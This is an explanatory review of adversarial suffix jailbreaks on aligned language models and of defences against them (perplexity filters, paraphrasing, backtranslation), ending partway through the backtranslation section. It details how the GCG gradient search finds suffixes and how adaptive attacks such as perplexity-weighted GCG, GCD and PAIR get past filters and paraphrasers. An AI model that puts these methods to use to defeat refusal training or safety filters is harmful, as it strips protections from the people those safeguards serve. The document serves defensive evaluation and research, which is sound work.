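# Defences against adversarial suffixes on aligned language models, and whether white-box attacks matter when a model is reached only through an API

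## What an adversarial suffix is and how gradients find one

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, usually unreadable, that an attacker adds to the end of a request so that a language model complies with something it would otherwise refuse. A search algorithm finds the string using the model's gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in the input would change the output. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known of these algorithms, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and much later work on suffixes builds on it.

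Operators want to know whether simple measures, such as filtering or rewriting strange inputs, stop these strings. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret and offers the model only through an API, an interface that accepts and returns text, may also ask whether the attack matters to it at all. Both answers depend a good deal on how the search works and what it exploits.

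### Refusal and the opening words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Each token of an answer therefore depends on both the request and the answer so far.

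Models learn this from enormous amounts of web text, some of it harmful. Developers then train them further on example answers and on human preferences between answers, so that they follow instructions but decline dangerous ones. Here, "aligned model" means only a model that has had this further training.

Safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, and 96.1% of the answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the base version of the model, which has had no refusal training, to open its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that a writer who opens by declining rarely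 goes on to give the instructions.

The same regularity helps the attacker. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let an aligned model continue, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. They also found that the next-token probabilities of aligned and base models along harmful answers differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training data. People do not write example answers that start to comply and then refuse. A model that always opens with a refusal during training also rarely produces a harmful opening that the training could penalise. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) also attributes it to developers penalising large departures from the original model to keep it useful,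 which favours a change confined to a few tokens.

Those measurements come from models that are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a new defence, still treats shallowness as a known property of current models, though it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim.

### The search

If the opening words of a response steer the rest, an attacker can target the opening alone. GCG therefore searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin by affirming and repeating the request, as in "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. Zou and colleagues considered targeting a specific harmful text, but that would tie the search to one request and one of many possible wordings. Targeting only the word "Sure" has a different flaw, because the search may find a suffix that makes the model drop the request and agree to something harmless.

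The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

loss = −log p(target opening | request + suffix)

where p is the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens, each given everything before it. The request and the target stay fixed. Only the suffix tokens change.

Changing them well is the hard part, because text is discrete. One cannot nudge a token slightly towards another as one can brighten a pixel. The way round this starts from how a model takes in text. It represents each token by a list of numbers, an embedding, looked up in a table. The lookup is equivalent to a multiplication of the table by a one-hot vector, which has a one at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain, a lookup has no derivative but a multiplication does. Differentiating the loss with respect to the one-hot vector gives one number for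 every token in the vocabulary, and the estimated effect of replacing token v by token w is the difference between their two numbers:

change in loss ≈ gradient for w − gradient for v

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced this trick to fool text classifiers. It saves computation because one backward pass through the network replaces a separate forward pass for every possible swap, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

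GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and repeats a short loop:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position of the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the replacement tokens with the most negative gradients, which promise the largest fall in loss.
3. Build a batch of candidate suffixes, each of which changes a single token, with the position and the shortlisted replacement drawn at random.
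4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its actual loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss.

In the original experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, the shortlist held 256 tokens per position, the batch held 512 candidates, and the loop ran for 500 steps. Each step therefore tested about a tenth of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps, and a full run took about 256,000 exact evaluations. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) put a run against two models at 513,000 evaluations, which is consistent with that figure, and estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. Because the attack is already so computationally demanding, a defence that multiplies the attacker's work has some value even if it stops no attacker outright.

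Step 4 takes nearly all of the computation. The algorithm cannot skip it and make the swap with the best gradient, because the gradient gives only a linear estimate of a swap's effect. That estimate is most accurate for very small changes, and a swap is a jump from one corner of the one-hot space to another. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), GCG and its predecessor AutoPrompt both rely on large batches to make up for this error. The gradient narrows hundreds of thousands of possible swaps to a few thousand plausible ones, and the algorithm then has to run the model to find out which are any good.

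The choice of which token swaps to test makes a surprising difference. HotFlip makes the swap the gradient ranks highest without testing it. AutoPrompt tests a batch of swaps at one position fixed beforehand, whereas GCG spreads the batch over the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt and GCG the same batch size and tried to make models produce an exact harmful sentence, which is harder than getting any harmful answer. GCG succeeded for 88% of sentences on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

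Two methods that optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens scored zero on both models. Zou and colleagues remark that attacking the embeddings directly is easy. However, the optimised embeddings typically do not correspond to actual tokens, and public interfaces do not accept embeddings.

### What GCG achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to measure the attack. It contains 500 harmful sentences, for the exact-output test above, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. They wrote 100 sentences and 50 behaviours by hand and had a model without refusal training generate more like them. The behaviours became a standard test set for attacks and defences.

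GCG, fitting a separate suffix to each of 100 behaviours, succeeded on 99% of them on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers also looked for universal suffixes, single strings that work on many requests. To find one, the algorithm sums the losses over 25 behaviours, adding each new behaviour only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. On 100 behaviours not used in the search, one such suffix succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2. Surprisingly, the universal suffix did much better on Llama-2 than suffixes fitted to one behaviour each. The same paper reported successes on closed models, which the researchers attacked without access to their internals.

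These results are dated, since they come from small 2023 models. Later work also found that suffixes vary more in how far they generalise. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, computed 1,200 suffixes on Google's Gemma2-2B, each for a single behaviour, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. These figures are only loosely comparable with those from 2023, because the suffixes were optimised for one behaviour instead of 25 and the scoring was stricter, but they clearly show that a typical suffix is not universal.

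### Suffixes and readable jailbreaks

The more familiar kind of jailbreak is a readable prompt that wraps the request in a role-play, a fictional frame or a claimed professional need. Such a semantic jailbreak works through its meaning. A person can write one without access to the model's internals, and a reader can usually see the trick. A GCG suffix mostly looks like a jumble of text from several languages and programming manuals. Zou and colleagues noticed that parts of some suffixes read like instructions about how to begin the answer, so the distinction is not absolute, although nobody chose those words for their meaning.

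GCG suffixes also differ from other suffixes in how they affect the model internally. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the model's internal state just before it starts to answer. GCG suffixes contributed more than one and a half times as much as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request's contribution fell almost to zero. The effect depends on information passing through the few formatting tokens between the user's text and the answer. When the researchers blocked information from the suffix to those tokens, previously successful jailbreaks consistently failed.

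The same experiments show that an affirmative opening does not always make an attack succeed. Some GCG prompts produced answers that began with "Sure" and then refused. When the researchers forced an affirmative opening but blocked the channel, over 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes. A successful suffix therefore does more than its loss function measures. The search optimises the affirmative opening as a convenient proxy, and the strings it finds also happen to suppress the request's influence.

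An adversarial suffix has two potential weaknesses that a fluent pretext, such as a role-play, lacks. It looks improbable as text, and because a search fitted its exact tokens to a particular model, altering them may break it. A defence that exploits either weakness can work very well against GCG but have little effect on a role-play.

### What the attacker can see

Whether a defence works also depends on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which GCG requires. Jain and colleagues use "white-box" for the strictest case, in which the attacker also knows every component of the defence. With grey-box access, the attacker knows the general design but lacks key parts, such as the model's weights or the filter in front of it. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs.

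In practice, an attacker can combine these levels of access. They can use white-box access to one model (a surrogate model) to compute a suffix, then send that suffix to a second model in a black-box attack.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. If an operator rejects unreadable inputs, an adaptive attacker adds a readability term to the loss. Testing a defence only on existing suffixes shows only whether it stops attacks designed without knowledge of it. Evaluations of this kind have a poor record. Jain and colleagues note that attackers had by then broken the detectors proposed for adversarial images, even when the detector's weights were secret.

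### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked requests that a judge counts as answered harmfully. The judge may be a person, another model or a simple rule, and the choice of judge can change the ASR by tens of percentage points.

The simplest rule searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) credits this rule to Zou and colleagues, although Zou and colleagues' own paper describes success as a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, with human judgement where necessary. The rule is free, fast and repeatable, but it counts gibberish as a successful jailbreak if none of the phrases appear. It can also count a fully harmful answer as a refusal because it contains the word "Sorry".

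Gibberish responses are not rare. A suffix that derails a model may cause them, and so may a defence that scrambles the prompt, in which case the rule counts harmless output as a failure of the defence. The rule is still in use. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its primary measure over about 215,000 responses, though it acknowledges the measure's errors and also uses a language-model judge.

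Model judges are better, though far from exact. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 responses, including responses to GCG attacks. The best judge, JADES, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. On a second set of 330 responses, which left out plain refusals, human labellers confirmed only 64.7% of the successes that the JailbreakBench judge reported. The study is a single-author preprint, and the 400-response set comes from the same work that introduced JADES, so JADES's top ranking deserves some caution.

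A judge's error rate of 5.8% distorts results most when a defence works well. If an attack truly succeeds 2% of the time and the judge detects every success, a 5.8% false-alarm rate would raise the measured success rate to about 7.7%. Small differences between strong defences may therefore come entirely from the judge's errors.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show how much GCG's measured success depends on the judge. They attacked three newer open-weight models using AdvBench and a set of harmful programming requests. They scored each answer both by checking for refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4o whether it was actually harmful.

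| Model | AdvBench, refusal phrases | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Programming, refusal phrases | Programming, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not reported | 4.0% | not reported | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, the stricter judge rejected a third of the apparent successes on Qwen and about two fifths of those on Llama. The phrase rule could not score GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, because the model's written-out reasoning rarely contains stock refusal phrases.

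Tan and colleagues conclude that attack success falls as models grow. Their data fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because the three models come from three developers with different training methods, and size is only one of many differences between them. The search was also small, with 100 candidates a step for 200 steps. That makes 20,000 evaluations, about 8% of the original budget.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by comparing model sizes within one family. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones resisted GCG better. Among classifiers without safety training, larger models were not reliably more resistant, and on a spam-detection task a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Howe and colleagues suspect that the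 resistance comes from safety training and that larger models learn more from it. They also found that GCG's success against undefended models rises smoothly with the computation the attacker uses, so the 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, obtained with little computation, is not an upper limit on the attack's success.

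## Detecting suffixes by how improbable they are: perplexity filters

A GCG suffix is a jumble of half-words and code fragments unlike anything a person would type. Any language model assigns tiny probabilities to most of the suffix's tokens, whereas most tokens in a fluent sentence get fairly high ones. A perplexity filter combines the probabilities of a prompt's tokens into one score, which is higher when the tokens are less probable. If the score is too high, the filter rejects the prompt before the aligned model answers it.

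### The score and the window

For a prompt of n tokens, the score is the average negative log-probability:

score = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)]

where each probability depends on the tokens that come earlier. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely options. The operator chooses a threshold, and prompts that score below it pass.

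The filter adds little to the cost of serving a model, according to Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on stopping instructions hidden in emails and documents from hijacking Gemini models. An aligned model already computes these probabilities as it reads a prompt, so a filter can reuse them. It can also take them from a separate, smaller model. Some models pick out adversarial stretches of text better than others, according to *LatentBreak* (2025), which tests several perplexity detectors against jailbreaks.

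Averaging over the whole prompt has a weakness, which an invented example can show. Suppose fluent text averages 3 on this score, a gibberish suffix of 20 tokens averages 9, and the threshold is 5, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 148.

| Text scored | Average | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-token request, no suffix | 3.0 | 20 | passes |
| 20-token request with suffix | 6.0 | 403 | rejected |
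| 180-token request with suffix | 3.6 | 37 | passes |
| Any 10 tokens inside the suffix | 9.0 | 8,103 | rejected |

The suffix doubles the score of the short request but barely moves the score of the long one. With these numbers, any fluent request of more than 40 tokens would get the suffix past the filter. *LatentBreak* describes a real attack of this kind, which combines a template of about 500 tokens with a suffix of about 25. The suffix makes up less than 5% of the text, so it has little effect on the average.

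The remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is a windowed filter, which Jain and colleagues also tested. It splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and rejects the prompt if any chunk's perplexity is too high, so fluent text elsewhere can't offset an improbable chunk. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) drop fixed windows and flag improbable tokens individually, taking neighbouring tokens into account.

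However, an average over ten tokens fluctuates much more than an average over 200, so in a narrower window a rare surname or a formula can push a harmless chunk over the threshold. The operator then has to raise the threshold or accept more false alarms.

### Results against ordinary GCG suffixes

Jain and colleagues tested both filters on five open-weight models of six or seven billion parameters, computing perplexity from each model's own probabilities. They set the plain filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful instruction in AdvBench, and the windowed filter's at the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those instructions, so every AdvBench instruction passes when it has no suffix. The filters target only strange text, and the model's refusal training has to handle plainly worded harmful requests.

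The windowed filter caught all the GCG prompts, and the plain filter let through 1% on ChatGLM-6B and none on the other models. However, AdvBench instructions are a single sentence each, so a 20-token suffix makes up a large part of the prompt. The experiment therefore didn't test the plain filter on prompts long enough to dilute the suffix's effect on perplexity.

The filters did worse on innocent prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions used to compare chatbots, the plain filter flagged 6% on average and the windowed filter 9%. The rate depended heavily on which model supplied the probabilities. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the instructions with ChatGLM-6B and 16% with Guanaco-7B, although the researchers had set both thresholds by the same rule.

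These rates look even worse given how rare attacks are. If one prompt in a thousand carried a suffix and the plain filter caught every attack, it would also flag about 63 benign prompts for each one. Jain and colleagues themselves call losing one benign request in ten untenable.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms affect some users more than others. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, to score about 175,000 benign prompts in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023). Proper English prose generally scored low. The high scores came from short prompts, particularly those containing non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Some benign prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Google DeepMind's report also lists code, web addresses and mathematics as sources of false alarms.

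A single typing error can make a perplexity filter reject a harmless prompt. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" as 137. Doubling the final letter raises it to 1,045. Alon and Kamfonas, also using GPT-2, found that the best single cut-off on their own data was almost exactly 1,000, so a filter using only that cut-off would reject the misspelt sentence.

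So a filter tuned on standard English would mostly inconvenience programmers, people who write in less common languages and people who spell badly. An operator could set a separate threshold for each kind of text, but would first have to identify the kind of text in each prompt. An attacker could also try to make a suffix resemble the kind with the loosest threshold.

Alon and Kamfonas found an improvement that takes less computation. They used GCG to generate about 1,400 attack prompts, nearly 90% of which had a perplexity above 1,000. The attack prompts were all fairly long, because GCG appends a suffix to a complete request, whereas many of the benign prompts with extreme scores were only a few words long. Short texts can have extreme scores partly because the average covers few tokens and the first words have little context to make them predictable. GPT-2 returned no valid perplexity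 for one-word messages such as "thanks" or "yes".

They therefore trained a small classifier on two numbers, perplexity and length in tokens. On held-out data it caught 355 of 359 working GCG prompts. The F2 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, giving more weight to the first. On machine-made attacks the classifier's F2 score was 99.1%, against 91.6% for a plain perplexity cut-off of 1,000. Since it missed four attacks, it could score that high only if it raised very few false alarms.

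It is less certain that the classifier would work as well in deployment. Two thirds of the benign prompts came from one instruction dataset, and real traffic is messier. The classifier was also trained on suffixes of GCG's default length, which an attacker can change. It missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set, whose perplexity is that of ordinary prose.

### Attacks that aim for low perplexity

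All of these results concern suffixes that nobody had designed to pass a filter. To build an adaptive attack, Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to GCG's loss:

loss = (1 − α) × target loss + α × perplexity loss

The weight α sets how much fluency counts in the search. At α = 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The attack weakened as α rose. Beyond 0.1 it became ineffective, and the suffixes soon did worse than sending the harmful request with no suffix.

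Shorter suffixes helped the attacker somewhat. With α still at 0.1, Jain and colleagues compared three lengths, and the results below are for the filter with ten-token windows. The last column multiplies the success rate by the evasion rate, which assumes that the two are independent. They probably aren't, since the most fluent suffixes may also be the weakest, so the product is at best a rough guide.

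| Suffix length | Attack succeeds | Passes windowed filter | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |

Five tokens may be too few to steer the model. Twenty should work better than ten because the search has more tokens to change, but each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings while the search budget stays the same. The position of the chunks may also matter, because a 20-token suffix always fills at least one ten-token chunk, whereas a 10-token suffix usually straddles two chunks that also contain fluent text.

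Jain and colleagues found this resistance surprising. With images, an optimiser can usually satisfy both parts of a combined objective like this one easily. They wrote that the weakness of text optimisers might change quickly or might not.

### Whether fluent attacks have to be weak

The low-perplexity suffixes may be weak because strings that override refusal are nearly always improbable, in which case a filter gives lasting protection. Another possible explanation is that such strings exist in readable form but GCG is bad at finding them. This is at least plausible, because GCG changes one token at a time, and an ordinary word in the middle of gibberish is still improbable. To reach a fluent phrase, the search would have to pass through many intermediate strings that improve neither term of the loss.

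In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko and colleagues (2024) hold different attacks to the same perplexity limit. They compute perplexity with an N-gram model, which estimates probabilities by counting how often short runs of tokens occur in a large body of text. The counts do not depend on the target model, so every attack faces the same test whichever model it targets, which was not possible with the filters of Jain and colleagues. An operator can also look up which run of tokens made a prompt fail the test.

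Under this limit, the success rate of unmodified GCG fell to about zero, as did that of PRS, an attack that makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that help. The researchers then adapted both attacks to stay within the limit, and both still succeeded more often than attacks designed to produce fluent text. This suggests that an attack does not need to be fluent to pass the filter. A limit loose enough for ordinary users also admits many strings that no ordinary user would write, and an attacker who knows the limit can search for suffixes that fall just within it.

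Boreiko and colleagues also tested a windowed filter based on the target model's own probabilities, the type that had performed best in 2023. It cut the attack success rate only from 90% to 62%. This result isn't directly comparable with that of Jain and colleagues because the attacks and thresholds differ, but it gives much less reason to rely on windowed filters.

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (GCD; Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) goes further and produces readable text. It keeps the outline of GCG's search, but GCG chooses candidate tokens using the gradient, which carries no information about grammar. GCD instead takes them from a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks using the words on both sides, so the candidates tend to fit their surroundings. The loss also includes a perplexity term.

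The researchers tested 48 harmful requests from the standard JailbreakBench set on four open-weight models. For each model they set the filter to reject the 10% of real user prompts with the highest perplexity, a larger share of ordinary users' prompts than the filters of Jain and colleagues rejected on average. The table shows attack success as judged by a classifier trained for the purpose.

| Target model | Perplexity limit | GCG, no filter | GCG, filter | GCD, filter | Average perplexity of GCD prompts |
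|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 536 | 68.8% | 0% | 97.9% | 105 |
| Mistral-7B | 245 | 77.1% | 0% | 100% | 44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 378 | 0% | 0% | 85.4% | 78 |
| Llama-3-70B | 304 | 4.2% | 0% | 70.8% | 66 |

The filter did not reduce GCD's success rate on any model. The average prompt was well within the filter's limits, so a somewhat stricter threshold would not have stopped it either. Both changes to the method seem to matter. When Turbal and colleagues removed the perplexity term and relied on plausible candidates alone, average perplexity on Llama-3-8B rose from 78 to 949, and the success rate with the filter on fell from 85% to 17%.

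The comparison favours GCD in some respects. Each attack had one hour per request, and the target models ran in a compressed form on which GCG performs poorly. Without a filter, GCG succeeded 25% of the time on the uncompressed Llama-3-8B, compared with 0% on the compressed version. This doesn't affect the main finding that GCD's own success rate held up with the filter in place.

The implications for suffixes are less clear. GCD writes an entire 80-token prompt, including the request, so it can spread its influence over four times as many tokens as a standard GCG suffix contains. A readable 20-token suffix attached to a fixed request could be much harder to find. Turbal and colleagues also tested only the whole-prompt filter. Prompts with an average perplexity of 78 can still contain a few odd phrases that a ten-token window might catch, but these figures don't show how often it would.

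Even so, the evidence now suggests that much of the trade-off in 2023 came from the optimiser. There are a reasonable number of readable prompts that defeat refusal training, and a better search finds them in well under an hour on these models. GCD does not need gradients, but it does need the target's token probabilities, which many attackers cannot get.

A perplexity filter takes very little computation and still stops the attack that anyone can download and run. Against attackers who know about it, the filter mainly forces them to use more natural text, and Google DeepMind reported that a filter of this kind works poorly once the hostile text is readable. Rejecting every flagged prompt also does the most harm to the innocent users described above. Jain and colleagues suggest passing high-scoring prompts to a second defence instead, such as one that rewrites them, so that a user who makes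 a typing error still gets an answer.

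## Rewriting the input: paraphrasing and retokenization

An operator can change a suspicious prompt before it reaches the aligned model instead of rejecting it, hoping to disrupt the suffix while preserving the prompt's meaning. A GCG suffix depends on its exact tokens, whereas a benign question can usually be phrased in many ways. Paraphrasing changes the words, while retokenization keeps every character and changes only how the tokenizer divides the text.

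### Paraphrasing and the model's own refusals

To paraphrase a prompt, the operator sends it to a second language model with an instruction to rephrase it. The aligned model then receives only the new version. A gibberish suffix has no meaning to preserve, so the paraphrase usually omits it. In one example from Jain and colleagues, the paraphrase reduced a request for a hacking plan and its attached suffix to a single clean sentence asking for the same plan. Vicuna had answered the original prompt but refused the paraphrase.

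The paraphraser in these experiments was ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and the suffixes came from a search on Vicuna and Guanaco. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | No suffix, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing brought the rate of harmful answers back to almost what it was without the suffix. It could hardly lower the rate further, because the paraphrased prompt is still a harmful request that the model has to refuse. Paraphrasing therefore protects a model only about as well as its refusal training does. Alpaca answers 95% of harmful requests even without an attack, so paraphrasing has almost no refusals to restore.

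The small drop on Alpaca, from 95% to 88%, has a different cause. ChatGPT sometimes refused to rephrase a harmful request, and Alpaca then received the refusal as its prompt. An attacker thus has to get past the refusal training of two models. A more cautious paraphraser would presumably stop more attacks, but it would also refuse more harmless requests.

These models date from 2023, but the result against ordinary suffixes has held up reasonably well. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase prompts for Llama-3-8B. GCG's success rate fell from 42% to 12%. The rates for three other gradient-based attacks, all with 20-token suffixes, fell from between 15% and 35% to between 4% and 11%.

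### What paraphrasing costs

Paraphrasing can worsen a model's responses to harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues found that performance on the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss probably came from ChatGPT, the paraphraser, occasionally answering an instruction instead of rephrasing it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

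The researchers also capped each paraphrase at 100 tokens, which is enough for a one-sentence instruction but not for a question about a long document. They expected larger losses on prompts that teach a task through examples. Paraphrasing would also interfere with requests that depend on exact wording, such as correcting a sentence or fixing a line of code.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, measured a smaller loss. They had GPT-4 rate answers to 80 benign questions from 1 to 10. With paraphrasing, the average fell from 8.71 to 8.43 for GPT-3.5, from 7.36 to 7.23 for Llama-2-13B and from 6.80 to 6.69 for Vicuna-13B. These ratings are hard to compare with AlpacaEval results, which count how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, because a slight but consistent decline can change many of those verdicts.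 On Vicuna, paraphrasing added about 9% to the average time per benign question. All these drawbacks matter less if the operator paraphrases only the prompts that a perplexity filter has flagged.

### Attacks that survive a paraphrase

Paraphrasing can fail against role-play jailbreaks because a good paraphrase preserves the role-play. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 polished a criminal role-play but kept its demand that the reply open affirmatively, and the target model complied. On Vicuna-13B, paraphrasing cut the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks by mutation and selection, only from 96% to 70%. With one of the handwritten jailbreaks, Vicuna gave harmful answers more often after paraphrasing.

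A suffix can also survive paraphrasing if it means something. Xiu and colleagues propose an attack that looks for short, fluent suffixes and adds tokens only when the search stalls. Its suffixes averaged about three tokens on Llama-3-8B, and it succeeded 98% of the time despite the paraphraser. The researchers think a short, meaningful phrase works through its meaning, which a faithful paraphrase keeps. Fluency alone does not seem to be enough. COLD-Attack, which also favours fluent text but uses a fixed 20 tokens, succeeded only 4% of the time.

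The figure of 98% is probably too high. The attack ran with the paraphraser in place for up to 30 rounds, and a request counted as broken if any answer along the way passed the judge. The judge combined five ratings, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.4 × harmfulness + 0.15 × (relevance + usefulness + non-refusal + coherence)

An answer needed a score of 0.6 to pass, so under this formula a completely harmless answer with full marks on the other four ratings would just pass. A meaningful suffix can also change the request, so some of the successes may be useful answers to a milder question. However, the researchers report that the scores agreed with their own reading of a sample, and they scored the other attacks the same way. A gap between 98% and 12% is unlikely to come from the scoring alone.

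Google DeepMind also found paraphrasing weak when it tested the defence on Gemini 2.0, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. A separate model paraphrased the retrieved text in which the attacker had hidden an instruction. Of the four defences that altered the prompt, paraphrasing and two others were only marginally successful, even against attacks optimised on an undefended model. The fourth, a plain warning at the end of the prompt, worked much better. Two of the three attacks used natural language, which a paraphraser would be expected to preserve. The results are also for the single best text that each attack method found, which is a harsher test than an average over many.

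### When the attacker knows about the paraphraser

A paraphraser is a language model, so an attacker can attack it too. Jain and colleagues point out that someone with the paraphraser's weights could optimise an input that makes it output a chosen string, including a suffix that works on the target model. They tried this with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser, and GCG found an input that made it output all ten tokens of a chosen string. This shows that the step is possible, but not how often the whole attack would succeed.

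Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, ran the whole attack in a related setting, against agents, which are models that can take actions with external tools. The attacker hid an instruction in the text that a tool returned. The table shows success rates on 100 test cases.

| Agent's model | Hidden instruction alone, no defence | With ordinary GCG string, paraphrased | With adaptive string, paraphrased |
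|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 56% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B | 9% | 8% | 54% |

Paraphrasing again reduced the success rate of ordinary GCG strings to roughly the rate without any string. Adaptive strings more than offset the paraphraser's effect. However, the attacker had the weights of every model and the exact wording of the paraphrasing instruction. The same model also served as both paraphraser and agent, which probably made the attack easier than if they had been different models.

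Keeping the paraphraser secret should help against optimised gibberish, because the attacker has no gradients for it and sees only the final answer. If the paraphraser samples its words at random, the same input can also come out differently each time. Jain and colleagues expected an attack under these conditions to be harder but left the question open, and Zhan and colleagues did not test it. Secrecy helps less if the paraphraser is a popular commercial model, because an attacker who guesses which one can send it prompts and study the results.

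Secrecy helps much less against readable attacks. Wang and colleagues tested PAIR, a black-box attack in which one language model writes a jailbreak and revises it based on the target's reply. They first ran PAIR on the undefended model and paraphrased the finished prompts, then ran it directly on the system with the paraphraser in place.

| Target model | No defence | Paraphrased, attack built on undefended model | Paraphrased, attack built on defended system |
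|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 22% | 36% |
| Llama-2-13B | 36% | 10% | 46% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92% | 20% | 96% |

Much of the protection that paraphrasing appears to give against readable jailbreaks (middle column) disappears once the attacker can practise on the real system (last column). Each rate comes from 50 requests, so the rise above the undefended rate on Llama-2 is five requests and may be chance. The difference on Vicuna is much less likely to be chance. PAIR never saw the paraphraser's weights or output, so hiding them would have made no difference.

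An operator could also produce several paraphrases and let the resulting answers vote, which would make the defence a form of smoothing.

### Backtranslation

The attacker writes the prompt, so any defence that works on the prompt starts with text under the attacker's control. Wang and colleagues propose working from the answer instead. Their defence, backtranslation, has four steps:

1. The target model answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the software returns a standard refusal and stops.
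2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses what request produced it.
3. The target model responds to the guessed request.
4. If the target refuses the guess, the software refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer, unchanged.

A response that gives instructions for theft suggests a request for them, whatever role-play or suffix produced it. The request guessed from the response is usually blunt, and aligned models refuse blunt requests well. Backtranslation therefore relies on the target's own refusal training, as paraphrasing does, but it never gives the user an answer to an altered version of their question.

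The second model sometimes guesses badly, and the target may then refuse a harmless prompt because of a request that nobody made. To limit this, the software computes how probable the start of the answer would be if the guess were right:

fit = average log p(answer token | guessed request, earlier answer tokens)

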